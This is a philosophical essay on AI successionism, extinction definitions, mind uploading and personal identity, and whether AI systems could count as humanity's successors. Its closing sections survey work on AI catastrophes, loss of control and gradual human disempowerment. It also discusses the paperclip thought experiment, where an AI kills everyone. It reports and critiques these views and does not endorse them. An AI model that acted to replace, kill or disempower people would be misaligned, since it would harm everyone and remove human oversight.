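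On this view, final extinction would put out the flame, and so would normative extinction if the successors were not conscious. Faggella opposes both outcomes, but would accept terminal extinction if the successor were worthy enough.

His podcast guests do not all imagine the same future. The cosmologist Martin Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence, and the title of his episode, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes consciousness a condition for stepping aside. Joe Carlsmith, who works on the philosophy of value and AI safety, prefers *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization* as the successor, which could include humans.

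Nobody seems to have counted the successionists. The New York audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US policy on AI, and Samuel concludes that the view is no longer fringe. Futurism reports that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks few people hold it but that they have great influence. The two assessments are compatible. But attending the event is weak evidence that someone holds the view, and weaker evidence that their employer does. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Some of the others were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going.

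Two guests told Samuel over drinks afterwards what they expected to happen to living people. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution and ours. The biologist expected only a select group to survive. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

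The researcher's idea of survival includes very little. A library is full of human text, but nobody would say that humanity had survived because its libraries had. An AI can do far more with the text than a library can, but it might do so without being conscious. Unlike Faggella and Rees, the researcher seems ready to accept normative extinction as well as terminal extinction, unless he would add consciousness as a condition.

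Effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, has been inconsistent about how much living people matter. One issue of its newsletter said the movement did not want to get rid of humans and called human flourishing a core value, according to Truthdig. Another said the movement "isn't human-centric". Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, agreed that the consciousness the movement hopes to preserve need not be human. Torres suspects the friendlier statements are marketing. They could also be sincere, since a person can be fond of humans and still think the future would go well without them. Verdon's answer shows that he would accept terminal extinction if conscious successors carried on, but not that he hopes for it.

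Samuel objects that successionists talk as if value came from a cosmic vantage point, when it is always value *to* someone, and "we're valuable to us". This is close to Williams's argument, and it works well against the researcher, whose machines might not value anything. It works less well against Faggella's view, because conscious successors would be valuable to themselves, so he could drop the cosmic language and speak only of what would matter to them. Samuel could then fairly ask why we should put the interests of beings who do not yet exist above our own.

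### Successors as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça also want us to consider building artificial successors, but for the opposite reason. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should preserve ourselves if we can. Successors could save part of that value if we were about to die out anyway.

Lavazza and Vilaça take the cosmic point of view seriously, as Faggella does, but use it to argue for keeping humans. They start with the value that would disappear with humanity, whereas Faggella asks how much value successors could add. They rely on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who says that a thing is important to the extent that it contributes to the total value of its domain. If there is no life beyond Earth, and human lives and achievements are worth far more than those of other animals, then humans account for most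 of the value in the universe, and losing them would be a cosmic loss.

They have in mind a slow emergency, such as irreversible climate change when nobody can move to another planet. A sudden nuclear war would leave no time to build successors, unless we had kept some ready.

The successors might be humanoid robots modelled on particular people. Lavazza and Vilaça take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to replace her daughter with a robot if the girl dies. Each robot would study one person's voice, posture, tastes and affections, and receive that person's memories as stories, images and sounds. The person would still die, because their mind would not be transferred directly from their brain. There would probably be too few robots to copy everyone, so someone would have to decide whom to copy and whether to leave out criminals, for example.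 Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that an algorithm might make such choices better than our usual methods.

They doubt that such robots would be conscious in the way we are, but still think it would be worth building them. The robots would keep human culture going and might behave morally, even making sacrifices for one another. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until beings like us existed again.

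Lavazza and Vilaça therefore oppose terminal extinction, which they consider a great loss, and final extinction, which they consider a greater one. They would prefer normative extinction to an empty planet, although many people who prize consciousness would consider the two about equally bad. If the robots brought back *Homo sapiens*, the extinction would have been demographic rather than terminal.

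If humanity were certain to die out within a century, Shiller would have as much reason as Lavazza and Vilaça to build successors. Shiller would still want machines to take over if humans could survive, whereas Lavazza and Vilaça would then have no reason to replace them.

A person can want artificial offspring now without wanting them to replace humans. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. People alive today would get that benefit, and they could still have human grandchildren.

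## Whether enhancement or uploading would end humanity

The artificial offspring that Shiller and Danaher discuss would be new beings, built in our place or alongside us. Many transhumanists hope instead to become posthuman themselves. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) describes the posthumans these transhumanists want as "transformed versions" of human beings, in contrast to machines that would displace us like an invasive species. If people were transformed without anyone dying from it, it is not obvious that anything would have gone extinct.

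### Four routes to a world without *Homo sapiens*

Imagine that 8 billion people give way to successors in one of four ways.

| Route | What happens | Time taken | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | Machines kill everyone and carry on without us | One year | 8 billion |
| Childlessness | Everyone freely stops having children, lives a full life and leaves the world to machines | About a century | 0 |
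| Modification | Doctors make small genetic changes to every child, until people could no longer interbreed with us | Ten generations, or about 300 years | 0 |
| Uploading | Everyone's mind moves to a computer by a procedure that destroys the brain | One year | 0 or 8 billion |

All four routes end in terminal extinction without final extinction, provided that nobody ever brings *Homo sapiens* back. If the successors count as human under the broad definition, none of the routes is an extinction, not even the one that involves killing.

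The four routes differ in how many people die early. If the average person had 40 years left, humanity would lose 320 billion years of life in the killing. Childlessness would shorten no lives, as long as the machines grew food and nursed the last old people. Modification would shorten none either, and if each generation numbered 8 billion, 80 billion people would be born during the change. The loss from uploading depends on whether the person who wakes up in the computer is the same person who underwent the procedure.

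Modification would be a phyletic extinction, and it is the clearest example of a change that could end a species without killing anyone. Every member of *Homo sapiens* would die of old age, as they would have anyway, but each generation of children would be less clearly human than the one before, until eventually no humans were left.

Equivalence theorists such as Torres would object to the killing but not, in principle, to childlessness or modification that people freely accepted. However, a generation that stops having children knows that this will end the species, while parents who agree to a modification are choosing a small improvement for one child. Ten generations of parents could end *Homo sapiens* this way without anyone having decided to.

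### Why no generation would be the last human one

The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce expects genetic enhancement to go roughly this way, starting with single genes and moving on to clusters and eventually to hundreds. If each step is small, an awkward argument applies:

1. Children born today are human.
2. If one generation is human, the next is too, because it differs so little from its parents.
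3. Therefore the tenth generation is human, and so is the thousandth.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. By the same reasoning, a man who lost one hair at a time would never go bald. The usual response is that "human", like "bald", has borderline cases, so the second premise is not strictly true at every step, even though no single step clearly makes it false.

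This makes the date of the extinction vague but not the extinction itself. Suppose a new generation is born every 30 years and everyone lives to 90. The first three modified generations are clearly human, the next four are borderline, and the rest are clearly not human. The last people who are clearly human die around year 180, and the last borderline ones around year 300. Nobody could say when between those dates *Homo sapiens* ended, but it would certainly be gone after year 300.

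A test for deciding which generations are borderline would help. The best-known one puts two populations in the same species if their members can have fertile offspring together, but it works badly across time. People alive today could have children with the tenth generation only by leaving frozen eggs or sperm, and even then the test would not sort the generations into two groups. Suppose two generations can interbreed if they are fewer than ten generations apart, but not otherwise. We could then have children with the ninth generation, and the ninth could have children with the tenth, but we could not have children with the tenth. Every generation from the first to the ninth would count as the same species as both us and the tenth.

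Bostrom's objection that such tests don't track what we value also applies in the opposite direction. Engineers might give people minds we could not understand at all without changing any gene involved in fertility, and by the interbreeding test these people would still be *Homo sapiens*.

In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), the transhumanist James Hughes says he thinks the line between humans and posthumans is arbitrary. He writes that we could draw it at the mastery of fire or at the first upload, and that "our species" may or may not have included the other hominids our ancestors killed or absorbed. Hughes is answering the bioethicist Nick Agar, who argued in 2010 that our values depend on what we are, so we have no reason to want capacities that would turn us into something else. Agar feared that radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate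 from ours.

The line is arbitrary, but this does not refute Agar, since a bald man really does differ from a hairy one wherever we draw the line between them. Hughes argues more convincingly that gradual enhancement leaves people among relatives and institutions they share with everyone else, so they have less reason to become the hostile class Agar feared. A woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia, and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, is still somebody's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. This argument is persuasive for people who live at the same time. It is less reassuring about the tenth generation, whose lives would overlap with those of the ninth and eleventh but not with ours.

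*The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres 2026), an article in The Nation, distinguishes technologies that enhance "humanity as humanity" from those that would turn us into something completely different. Torres accepts pacemakers, cochlear implants and electrodes for Parkinson's disease as enhancements of the first kind, and admits that people have merged with technology in a loose sense since *Homo habilis* made stone tools. The distinction is clear enough for a pacemaker or an upload, but it is harder to apply to modification over many generations, because each generation could truthfully say that it had only enhanced its children and the result would still be a different species.

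### Legacy humans

On the modification route every child is modified, which is unlikely to happen without compulsion. The AI researcher and transhumanist Ben Goertzel suggests, according to Truthdig, that there could be "legacy humans" who persist into the posthuman era. If one family in 10,000 refused modification, there would be

8,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 800,000

of them, which is 20 times the highest estimate of a viable human population that Torres cites. *Homo sapiens* would then live on beside the new species.

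The interbreeding test works much better here, because the two populations live at the same time. If they could still have children together, the legacy humans might also disappear by marrying into the larger population over many generations, until no unmodified people were left. This could happen without anyone dying early or refusing to have children.

Torres uses the term "coexistence view" for the hope that humans and posthumans will live side by side. Torres thinks this is wholly implausible, because we would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources they wanted for other things. Truthdig compares legacy humans to gorillas in a zoo, or to pets.

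This prediction depends on posthumans keeping only what is useful to them. People keep many things that aren't useful, although our treatment of gorillas is a reason for concern. The legacy humans would also need few resources, like the small human communities that Shiller would allow.

Torres could fall back on a weaker claim, that coexistence would be dangerous and that the danger would never go away. Suppose the legacy humans had a 1 per cent chance of dying out in each century. Their chance of lasting 10,000 years would be

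0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

and their chance of lasting 100,000 years would be about 0.00004. A mild danger makes extinction nearly certain if it persists for long enough. But the same arithmetic applies to a world without posthumans, where asteroids and pandemics would threaten us every century. Legacy humans would be worse off only if their neighbours added more danger than they removed, and a civilization able to deflect asteroids and cure any disease might remove a good deal.

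### Two theories of what it takes to survive

The simplest form of uploading destroys the brain. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes a procedure in which technicians freeze the brain, slice it into layers, record the neurons and their connections in each layer, and load the results into a simulation. The next section discusses whether anything in the simulation would be conscious. Even if the upload were conscious and had all the memories and traits of the original person, it would still be an open question whether that person had survived.

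According to biological theories of identity, a person survives only as long as a certain living thing does, either the whole organism or its brain. Olson defends a view of this kind in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, arguing that we appear to be animals, the same size and weight as the ones we see in the mirror. An animal can replace all its matter gradually, by eating and breathing, but not all at once. It also can't be sent as a message, just as a dog can't be sent by telegraph, however detailed the description. Whether a scan destroys the animal or leaves it unharmed, the animal does not move to the computer. Olson adds that the same is true of a brain, so uploading would not move us to a computer even if we were brains.

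According to psychological theories of personal identity, survival depends on continuity of mind. You are the person who went to sleep in your bed last night because your memories, beliefs and intentions come from that person's in the right way. If survival requires nothing more, the material of the brain should not matter, and an upload could be you.

Philosophers are divided over personal identity. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, reported by Chalmers, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological theory and 17 per cent a biological one. Although they were not asked about uploading, they did consider a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere out of new matter. Overall, 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. Among those who favoured psychological theories, 67 per cent chose survival and 22 per cent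 death. Among those who favoured biological theories, 12 per cent chose survival and 70 per cent death.

### Torres's duplication argument

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that uploading a mind is not the same as uploading a self. Anyone could copy an uploaded mind as easily as any other program. If there were two copies of you and one died, you would be both alive and dead. If one were in France and the other in China, you would be in two places at once. Torres argues that neither makes sense, so a self cannot be duplicated and you could not upload yourself. Torres also cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls pressing the upload button a "technologically sophisticated" form of suicide.

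The examples show that two copies cannot both be you, but they leave open whether a single upload that nobody ever copies is you. Olson argues that it is not. Loading the scan into a second computer changes nothing about what happens to your brain or to the first computer. If scanning your brain and loading the scan into a computer is enough to make the first upload you, it should be enough to make the second upload you as well. Since they can't both be you, the process is not enough, even when there is only one upload.

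One way to resist is to add a condition to the psychological theory, so that you survive as someone who continues your mental life only if nobody else does so too. Olson finds this arbitrary, and the four-route example shows why. If everyone uploaded once, there would be 8 billion uploads and no deaths. If a technician loaded every scan twice, there would be 16 billion uploads, all sure that they had survived, and 8 billion deaths caused only by the second loading. Olson points out that, with this condition, even a harmless scan could be fatal. If Martians secretly scanned your brain tonight and created an upload from it, you would cease to exist, and the person in your bed tomorrow would be someone new with your memories.

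Derek Parfit's reply gives up much less of what people want from uploading. As Chalmers explains it, Parfit considers a person whose two brain hemispheres are put into different bodies, where each continues to work well. The original person cannot be identical to both of the resulting people, since they are not identical to each other. Parfit infers that psychological continuity, which he calls relation R, is what matters in survival, rather than identity. The original person has this relation to both resulting people.

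Parfit can therefore accept everything Torres says about France and China. You would not be in two places at once, because strictly speaking neither copy would be you. If the copy in France died, nobody would be both dead and alive, because the copies are different people. But you would have had in each copy what you normally have in your own future, and it would be odd to regard having this twice as equivalent to being shot. On this view, Torres is right about identity but wrong to suggest that it is what we should worry about.

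Olson tests Parfit's view by imagining that kidnappers will scan your brain without damaging it, create an upload, and then torture either the upload or the human being who wakes up in your body, whichever you choose. If relation R is what matters, a selfish person should have no preference before the scan. Olson would much rather they tortured the upload, and most people would probably agree. He allows that his reaction may be mistaken. It might be a habit formed in a world where no mind has ever continued in more than one body, though that explanation is also convenient for defenders of uploading.

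Other philosophers and enthusiasts deny that the examples are incoherent. Carboncopies' *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* treats identity as a type, which has instances but no location. For example, *Moby-Dick* can be in France and China at once, and burning one copy does not destroy the novel. Olson objects that a novel doesn't think or change, whereas a person falls asleep and wakes up. Physical copies of a pattern can change, but then the people seem to be the copies rather than the pattern.

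Another possibility is that people extend through time as railway lines extend through space. Two people could share a body until the upload, just as two lines can share a stretch of track before diverging. Neither person would ever be in two places at once. This view is consistent, but it has a surprising consequence: if everyone is going to upload into two computers next year, then 16 billion people are alive today, with two sharing each body.

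Torres also has to explain why the argument doesn't apply to ordinary people. If a machine could build an exact physical duplicate of you, you could be duplicated in the same sense as an upload, but nobody would conclude that you are not a self now. The mere possibility of being copied therefore can't prevent an upload from being a self.

### Replacing a brain one piece at a time

Chalmers himself has doubts about destructive uploading. Suppose a scan leaves Dave unharmed and creates an upload, DigiDave. It is natural to say that the man with the body is still Dave, with a right to Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying Dave's body could turn DigiDave into Dave.

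On the closest-continuer theory, a person could survive uploading, because you survive as whichever later being is most closely related to you. Dave's upload, DigiDave, is therefore Dave only if the biological Dave, who is the better candidate, no longer exists. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for Dave's survival to depend on what happens to somebody else.

Chalmers also gives an argument that a person could survive uploading if it were gradual. In his example, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave, and no later month makes more difference than the first. After 100 months he has no biological brain left, so it seems that Dave has survived as an upload. Someone who disagrees has to say either that one of the replacements killed him or that he died gradually. Chalmers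 thinks it is hard to accept that one replacement killed him, especially if each step replaces only a single neuron. He responds to the idea of gradual death by asking why the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains isn't gradually killing us too.

This is a sorites argument, like the one about generations, and it is open to the same reply. Ten generations of small changes do not keep a species the same, so 100 small changes might not keep a person the same. But Chalmers's case is stronger because Dave still thinks and feels just as he did at the start, while the tenth generation is very unlike us. Vagueness is also easier to accept about a species than about a person. We can say that *Homo sapiens* more or less ended around year 240, but it would be strange to tell Dave that he will more or less be around next year.

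Chalmers then speeds up the procedure. If Dave would survive it over 100 months, he would presumably survive it over 100 hours, 100 minutes or a few seconds, and it is hard to see why an instant replacement would be different. Critics can reply that survival depends on the intermediate stages, just as a ship may survive having all its planks replaced one by one, while a new ship built to the same plan is a different ship. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but would hesitate before an instant destructive upload.

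The futurist Ray Kurzweil holds a similar combination of views. According to Mind Matters (2025), he suggests that a copy of you probably isn't you, but that replacing your neurons gradually would preserve your identity. Mind Matters objects that both methods preserve the same pattern, so something else must make the difference, and proposes that it is the soul. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks we are nothing but patterns, but it doesn't follow that the difference is the soul. Gradual replacement also differs from copying because one brain keeps working throughout, with old and new parts operating together.

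Olson concedes that it is much harder to construct a case of branching for gradual uploading, because no complete scan exists to load into a second computer. But once Dave has become software, someone could copy that software the next day. Gradual replacement would avoid branching during the upload, but afterwards Dave would face the same puzzle about copies as anyone else who had been uploaded.

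### Eight billion deaths or none

Applied to the whole population, with one upload each and no biological brains left afterwards, the theories give these results.

| Theory | Early deaths if everyone uploads at once | Early deaths if everyone uploads gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 8 billion | 8 billion, perhaps at no exact moment |
| Psychological, with no branching allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Closest continuer | 0 | 0 |
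| Parfit's view | Nobody loses what matters in survival | Nobody loses what matters in survival |
| Survival requires the stages in between | 8 billion | 0 |

On the biological theory, universal uploading would kill everyone and leave only digital copies. On the psychological theory, people would survive being uploaded. That makes it the strangest of the four routes, because *Homo sapiens* would go extinct while everyone who had belonged to it was still alive. This is possible if a person can stop being human. In the same way, if every child alive today grew up and nobody had any more, there would be no children in the world, though none of them had died. Finneron-Burns, who thinks humanity requires human bodies, would say that humanity had ended on either theory.

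Gradual uploading need not end the species if it replaces only the brain. People with silicon brains and otherwise ordinary bodies could still fall in love and have children, who would be born with ordinary brains. *Homo sapiens* would end only if people gave up their bodies or stopped having children.

The number of early deaths also depends on timing. The figure of 8 billion assumes that people give up healthy bodies with decades left. If everyone waited until the last day of a full life before uploading, there would be almost no early deaths, whichever theory of identity is correct. People would be risking a few hours for the chance of a much longer future. Altman's arrangement with Nectome would also take effect only at his death. Scans that left the brain intact would avoid early deaths too, because everyone could go on living beside their upload. *Homo sapiens* would then survive unless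 people also stopped having children.

Anyone who wanted the whole world to upload would need to be very sure of their theory. The procedure either preserves people or it doesn't, so someone who thought it 90 per cent likely that uploads survive would be accepting a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody, which is an expected loss of 800 million lives. Trying it on volunteers first would not settle the matter, because the uploads would remember going in and would say that they were fine whether or not the volunteers had survived. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives who have uploaded gradually, most will come to believe that it is a form of survival. He is probably right, but their belief would not be evidence that it was true.

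### The "merge" with AI

The dispute has lately moved from thought experiments to the stated aims of AI companies. On 1 May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. In the Nation article, Torres contrasts this with a 2017 blog post in which Altman said that our best chance of surviving superintelligence was to "merge" with it. Altman has suggested that a merge might begin with close friendships with a chatbot. He told The New Yorker in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" was uploading our brains, and that he would love to do it.

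Altman can consistently want people to merge with machines and not want them to be replaced, if uploads are the same people as the originals. Torres gives two independent reasons for denying that Altman is offering survival. The first is the duplication argument, which concerns individuals, and the second, in the Nation article, concerns the species. The article argues that we would classify uploads as a new species of "digital posthumans" because they would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories at a click. That can be true even if every upload is the same person as before. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that the fusion of people and machines may be the next stage of human evolution, but that could still mean the end of our species, since a species can end by evolving into something else.

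If the duplication argument worked, it would also weaken Torres's contrast between transformed people and machines that displace us. Uploads would be new digital beings that resembled the dead, and they would be our successors in the same sense as a well-informed AI. Transhumanists who uploaded themselves in the hope of living on would be replaced instead.

Uploads who shared memories might stop being separate people. Torres expects the boundaries between them to become porous until everyone merges into a "giant amorphous digital hive mind". The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* similarly describes a mass of consciousnesses with mostly the same memories and no persons left. This reverses the duplication puzzle, because eight billion people cannot all be identical to one mind for the same reason that one person cannot be identical to two. So even a psychological theorist who thinks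 everyone survives uploading might have to count up to 8 billion deaths at the merger. Parfit could again say that what matters had survived, though any one person's share of the combined memories might be very small. But uploading does not require such a merger, and Torres does not explain why uploads who valued their privacy would agree to it.

Torres thinks a milder merge has already begun. When Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew someone in the class who had used a chatbot to produce a whole assignment, two-thirds raised their hands. Torres suggests that if AI suddenly disappeared, students who depend on it might experience the loss as a serious but reversible form of brain damage. This dependence may be a good reason to worry about education, but it doesn't affect whether *Homo sapiens* survives, since a student who can't write an essay without help is still human.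 If the dependence became deep enough, it would matter to someone who identifies humanity with reasoning and culture.

Universal uploading by consent looks very unlikely. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) writes that there are about 8.3 billion people on Earth and that about 8.3 billion of them do not want digital posthumans to take over. Torres cites no poll, and the figure is plainly rhetorical, but even if half the world agreed to upload, about 4 billion people would remain biological humans.

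The Nation article predicts something much less equal, in which the rich upload themselves and the "99.9 percent" are shut out. Of 8 billion people, only 8 million would become digital. Torres expects the majority to be enslaved and then eliminated, and attributes this forecast to Altman. But the remarks Torres quotes are about a conflict between humans and machines if we *fail* to merge, which either side might win. The claim that the rich would keep uploading to themselves is Torres's own, based on how they live now, with their gated communities and bunkers. If it is correct, theories of personal identity would matter only to whether those 8 million people survived. Everyone else would keep their bodies, and *Homo sapiens* would go extinct only if the uploaded elite killed them, drove them into poverty so severe that they died out, or persuaded them to stop having children.

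## Whether AI systems could count as humanity's successors

An upload begins as a particular person's mind, so we can at least ask whether that person survives in it. That question doesn't arise for an AI system trained from scratch, because it didn't begin as anyone's mind. If such systems outlived us, they would not be us under any theory of personal identity, and humanity could continue in them only if a lineage separate from ours can carry it on.

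### What writers require of a successor

Writers set different conditions, partly because they answer different questions. In the Salon article, Torres asks what makes something a successor at all, and requires little more than coming after us. Bostrom, Ord, and Greaves and MacAskill ask what would make a successor part of humanity. Others ask what kind of successor we could be content to leave the world to.

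Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has given an answer of this last kind, though he is best known for warning that a superintelligence built in the near future would kill everyone. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile article by Torres, quotes him as saying that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if nothing else would reliably produce superintelligences that cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun. Yudkowsky added that we do not face this choice. His conditions concern what the successors feel and how they treat one another, not whether they remember or resemble us.

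Vilaça (2026) sets a different condition in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, a reply to Torres. He says the last-resort successors that he and Lavazza proposed should carry as much of our human value as possible.

| Condition | Who requires it |
|---|---|
| Coming after us | Torres, for anything to be a successor |
| Coming from us | Ord; Greaves and MacAskill |
| Coming from Earth and being intelligent | Bostrom (2013) |
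| Carrying on human value, including our culture | Lavazza and Vilaça |
| Being conscious | Yudkowsky, Faggella and Rees, for a successor they would welcome |
| Being able to act on moral reasons | Ord |
| Having a moral status comparable to ours | Greaves and MacAskill |
| Having a human body | Finneron-Burns, for humanity to continue |

AI systems would easily meet the condition of coming from us. Even a machine designed by other machines would indirectly owe its existence to us. It is less clear whether such a machine would be our "descendant", the word that Greaves and MacAskill use, and Torres treats this as a separate test that a superintelligence would have to pass.

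Inheriting our culture could mean knowing it or caring about it. An AI that learned from human text might be able to recite every surviving poem and explain every religion without caring about poetry or religion, just as a burglar who reads a family's letters learns its history without inheriting its values. The AI company researcher who told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in AI based this claim on the fact that AI learns from our text, but that by itself guarantees only that AI will know our culture.

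### The paperclip case

Torres tests the idea of a successor on a well-known thought experiment in which engineers give a very powerful AI the harmless-sounding goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI kills everyone because it could use the atoms in our bodies, not because it hates us, and then goes on making paperclips.

The AI that kills humanity in this case is also our successor, so the extinction is terminal but not final. Torres calls it "a technological case of parricide". The extinction is also normative, because a successor that only makes paperclips lacks something it ought to have.

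It may not matter much that the extinction isn't final. Suppose the AI's power supply fails the day after the last human dies, because nobody is left to repair it. The planet would be as empty as after an asteroid strike. But we had a successor when we disappeared, so on a strict reading the extinction was normative and not final. A definition could avoid this result by requiring successors to last for some time or be able to sustain themselves.

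Torres does not say whether the paperclip maker is conscious. It might feel nothing, or it might be a single vast mind that takes intense pleasure in every paperclip and has hopes and disappointments as real as ours. Both versions can fall under the same type in Torres's classification, since a person may think that a life spent on paperclips lacks something essential, however enjoyable it is, but some of the broad definitions distinguish between them.

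| Definition of humanity | The AI feels nothing | The AI is conscious and enjoys its work |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* only | Extinct | Extinct |
| Bostrom (2013) | Survives, if a machine can count as life | Survives, if a machine can count as life |
| Ord | Extinct, unless the AI can act on moral reasons | Extinct, unless the AI can act on moral reasons |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Extinct, if moral status requires consciousness | Survives, if the AI is our descendant and its moral status is comparable to ours |

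Under Bostrom's definition, an AI counts as humanity's successor if it comes from Earth, is intelligent and counts as life. Under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, it counts if its interests matter as much as ours, so humanity would survive even if only one such AI remained. Finneron-Burns doubts that two human survivors would be enough to make up humanity, and so would be unlikely to accept a single AI.

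People who apply these definitions can agree about what happened and still reach different verdicts, because Bostrom's definition depends on where a being comes from and what it can do, while Greaves and MacAskill's depends on whether its interests matter. Neither depends on how the being spends its time, so a machine that composed symphonies for ever would be classified the same way as the paperclip maker if it had the same kind of mind.

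Vilaça objects that Torres relies too much on imagined superintelligences. He and Agar have argued that such "charismatic" threats can distract us from dangers for which there is better evidence. That is a fair point about how much to worry about each danger, and Torres also declines to endorse the story of a superintelligence that kills everyone. But the objection doesn't affect the use of the paperclip case here, because an unlikely case can show that two definitions conflict just as well as a likely one.

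### The two worlds

To explain why humanity's successors might have to be conscious, Torres compares our world with an outwardly identical one inhabited by what philosophers call zombies, beings that have no experiences.

The two worlds differ only in experience, so any difference in their value must come from experience. Torres says that most people in the TESCREAL movements would consider the second world to have no value at all.

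Someone who thinks cathedrals, proofs and string quartets are valuable in themselves could reject that verdict and prefer the second world, which still has them, to a bare planet. Lavazza and Vilaça's willingness to build robots that might not be conscious as we are suggests some sympathy with this view. But it is hard to see what a string quartet is worth in a world where nobody will ever consciously hear it.

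Other philosophers doubt that the second world is possible. According to functionalism, a mind is conscious because of how its parts work together, so beings that worked exactly as we do would have experiences too. Functionalism does not imply that every capable machine is conscious. A machine could write good poetry by a process quite unlike ours, and functionalists would then have to find out whether that process also produces experience.

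The comparison does not show that consciousness is enough. A third world where everyone was conscious and in constant pain might well be worse than the world of zombies. Yudkowsky's conditions partly address this, since he wants successors to have fun as well as be conscious.

### When everyone knows who survived

The zombies in Torres's second world would behave as we do, even saying that they were conscious and writing novels about grief, so no test based only on what they said and did could distinguish them from us. Real machines might be easier to judge, because we could also examine how they worked, but we would need the right theory of consciousness to know what to look for.

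Suppose explorers from another planet arrive in the year 3000 and find a civilization of machines. The records are complete. The explorers know when the last human died, who built the machines and how every circuit works, so they can say for certain that *Homo sapiens* is gone and that it left successors. They then ask whether humanity is extinct in Greaves and MacAskill's sense. They think it 40 per cent likely that the machines are conscious. If the machines are conscious, the explorers think it 50 per cent likely that their moral status is comparable to that of humans, and if not, they think such a status impossible. Assuming that the machines count as our descendants, the chance that humanity has survived is

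0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The explorers already know that there are no human survivors, so another search would not resolve their doubts. Their first doubt is about a fact that may be impossible to discover. Their second is partly about ethics, so two explorers could agree on everything the machines felt and still disagree about it. The same doubts affect normative extinction when the property that a successor ought to have is consciousness or moral status. They don't affect terminal extinction, which depends only on what has happened to *Homo sapiens*.

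People deciding whether to hand the world to machines would be in a worse position than the explorers, because they would have to judge what the machines were and also predict what the machines would become.

### How recent papers classify AI catastrophes

Many writers on AI risk avoid these problems by classifying disasters according to what happens to people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026 by Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, separates three things that an AI catastrophe could destroy:

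- **Biological survival.** Losing it is human extinction in the narrow sense.
- **Civilizational capacity.** Its permanent loss is irreversible collapse. People may still be alive, but they can never rebuild a viable civilization, even one quite unlike ours.
- **Human agency.** Its permanent loss is disempowerment. People may be numerous and prosperous, but they have no meaningful influence over where civilization is going and no realistic way to regain it.

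A global disaster could leave people able to rebuild, and disempowerment could happen gradually without any disaster. Institutions might hand one decision after another to AI systems because they were faster or more reliable. Each handover could be sensible, and officials might keep their formal powers, but in time nobody would be able to use those powers to change anything.

The outcomes can also overlap, so we can't find the chance of escaping all three by multiplying. Suppose that, after some failure of AI, we have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding extinction, an 80 per cent chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 70 per cent chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Multiplying gives

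0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

If everyone died, civilization and human agency would presumably be lost too, so the 10 per cent of cases that end in extinction are already included in both the 20 per cent that end in collapse and the 30 per cent that end in disempowerment. At least one of the three outcomes therefore happens in 30 to 40 per cent of cases, which leaves a 60 to 70 per cent chance of avoiding all three.

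The Sienickis classify human extinction as an existential catastrophe because they assume that it would end humanity's prospects. They write that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification. The conditions in the first table are attempts to define continuity.

They also point out that an AI need not be conscious or hostile to be dangerous. An AI that lacked consciousness could kill all humans, and on several of the views above it could not then count as humanity's successor.

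Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, likewise set consciousness aside. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain to be met, and then reliably achieve them. Anything that can set goals can be in control, including people, companies and some AI systems. They point out that we already say a company "wants" to make a profit without supposing that it feels anything.

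On this definition, losing control of an AI differs from losing control of our own lives. Humans could lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI systems disrupted the food supply without running it. Chin and colleagues think people can lose some control to systems far less capable than a superintelligence, and that this already happens. Other writers they discuss focus on how serious and lasting a loss of control would be, or on how people could lose power. Bales distinguishes between AI systems that dominate us, systems that take away our ability to get what we want, and systems that play the main part in deciding humanity's future.

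Control also comes in levels. When the *Titanic* sank, the captain lost control of his ship and then died. Some of the surviving passengers lost their luggage and arrived late, but still achieved their more important goals of staying alive and reaching America. A disempowered humanity could be in the opposite position, with people getting the dinners, holidays and careers they want but having no say in anything more important.

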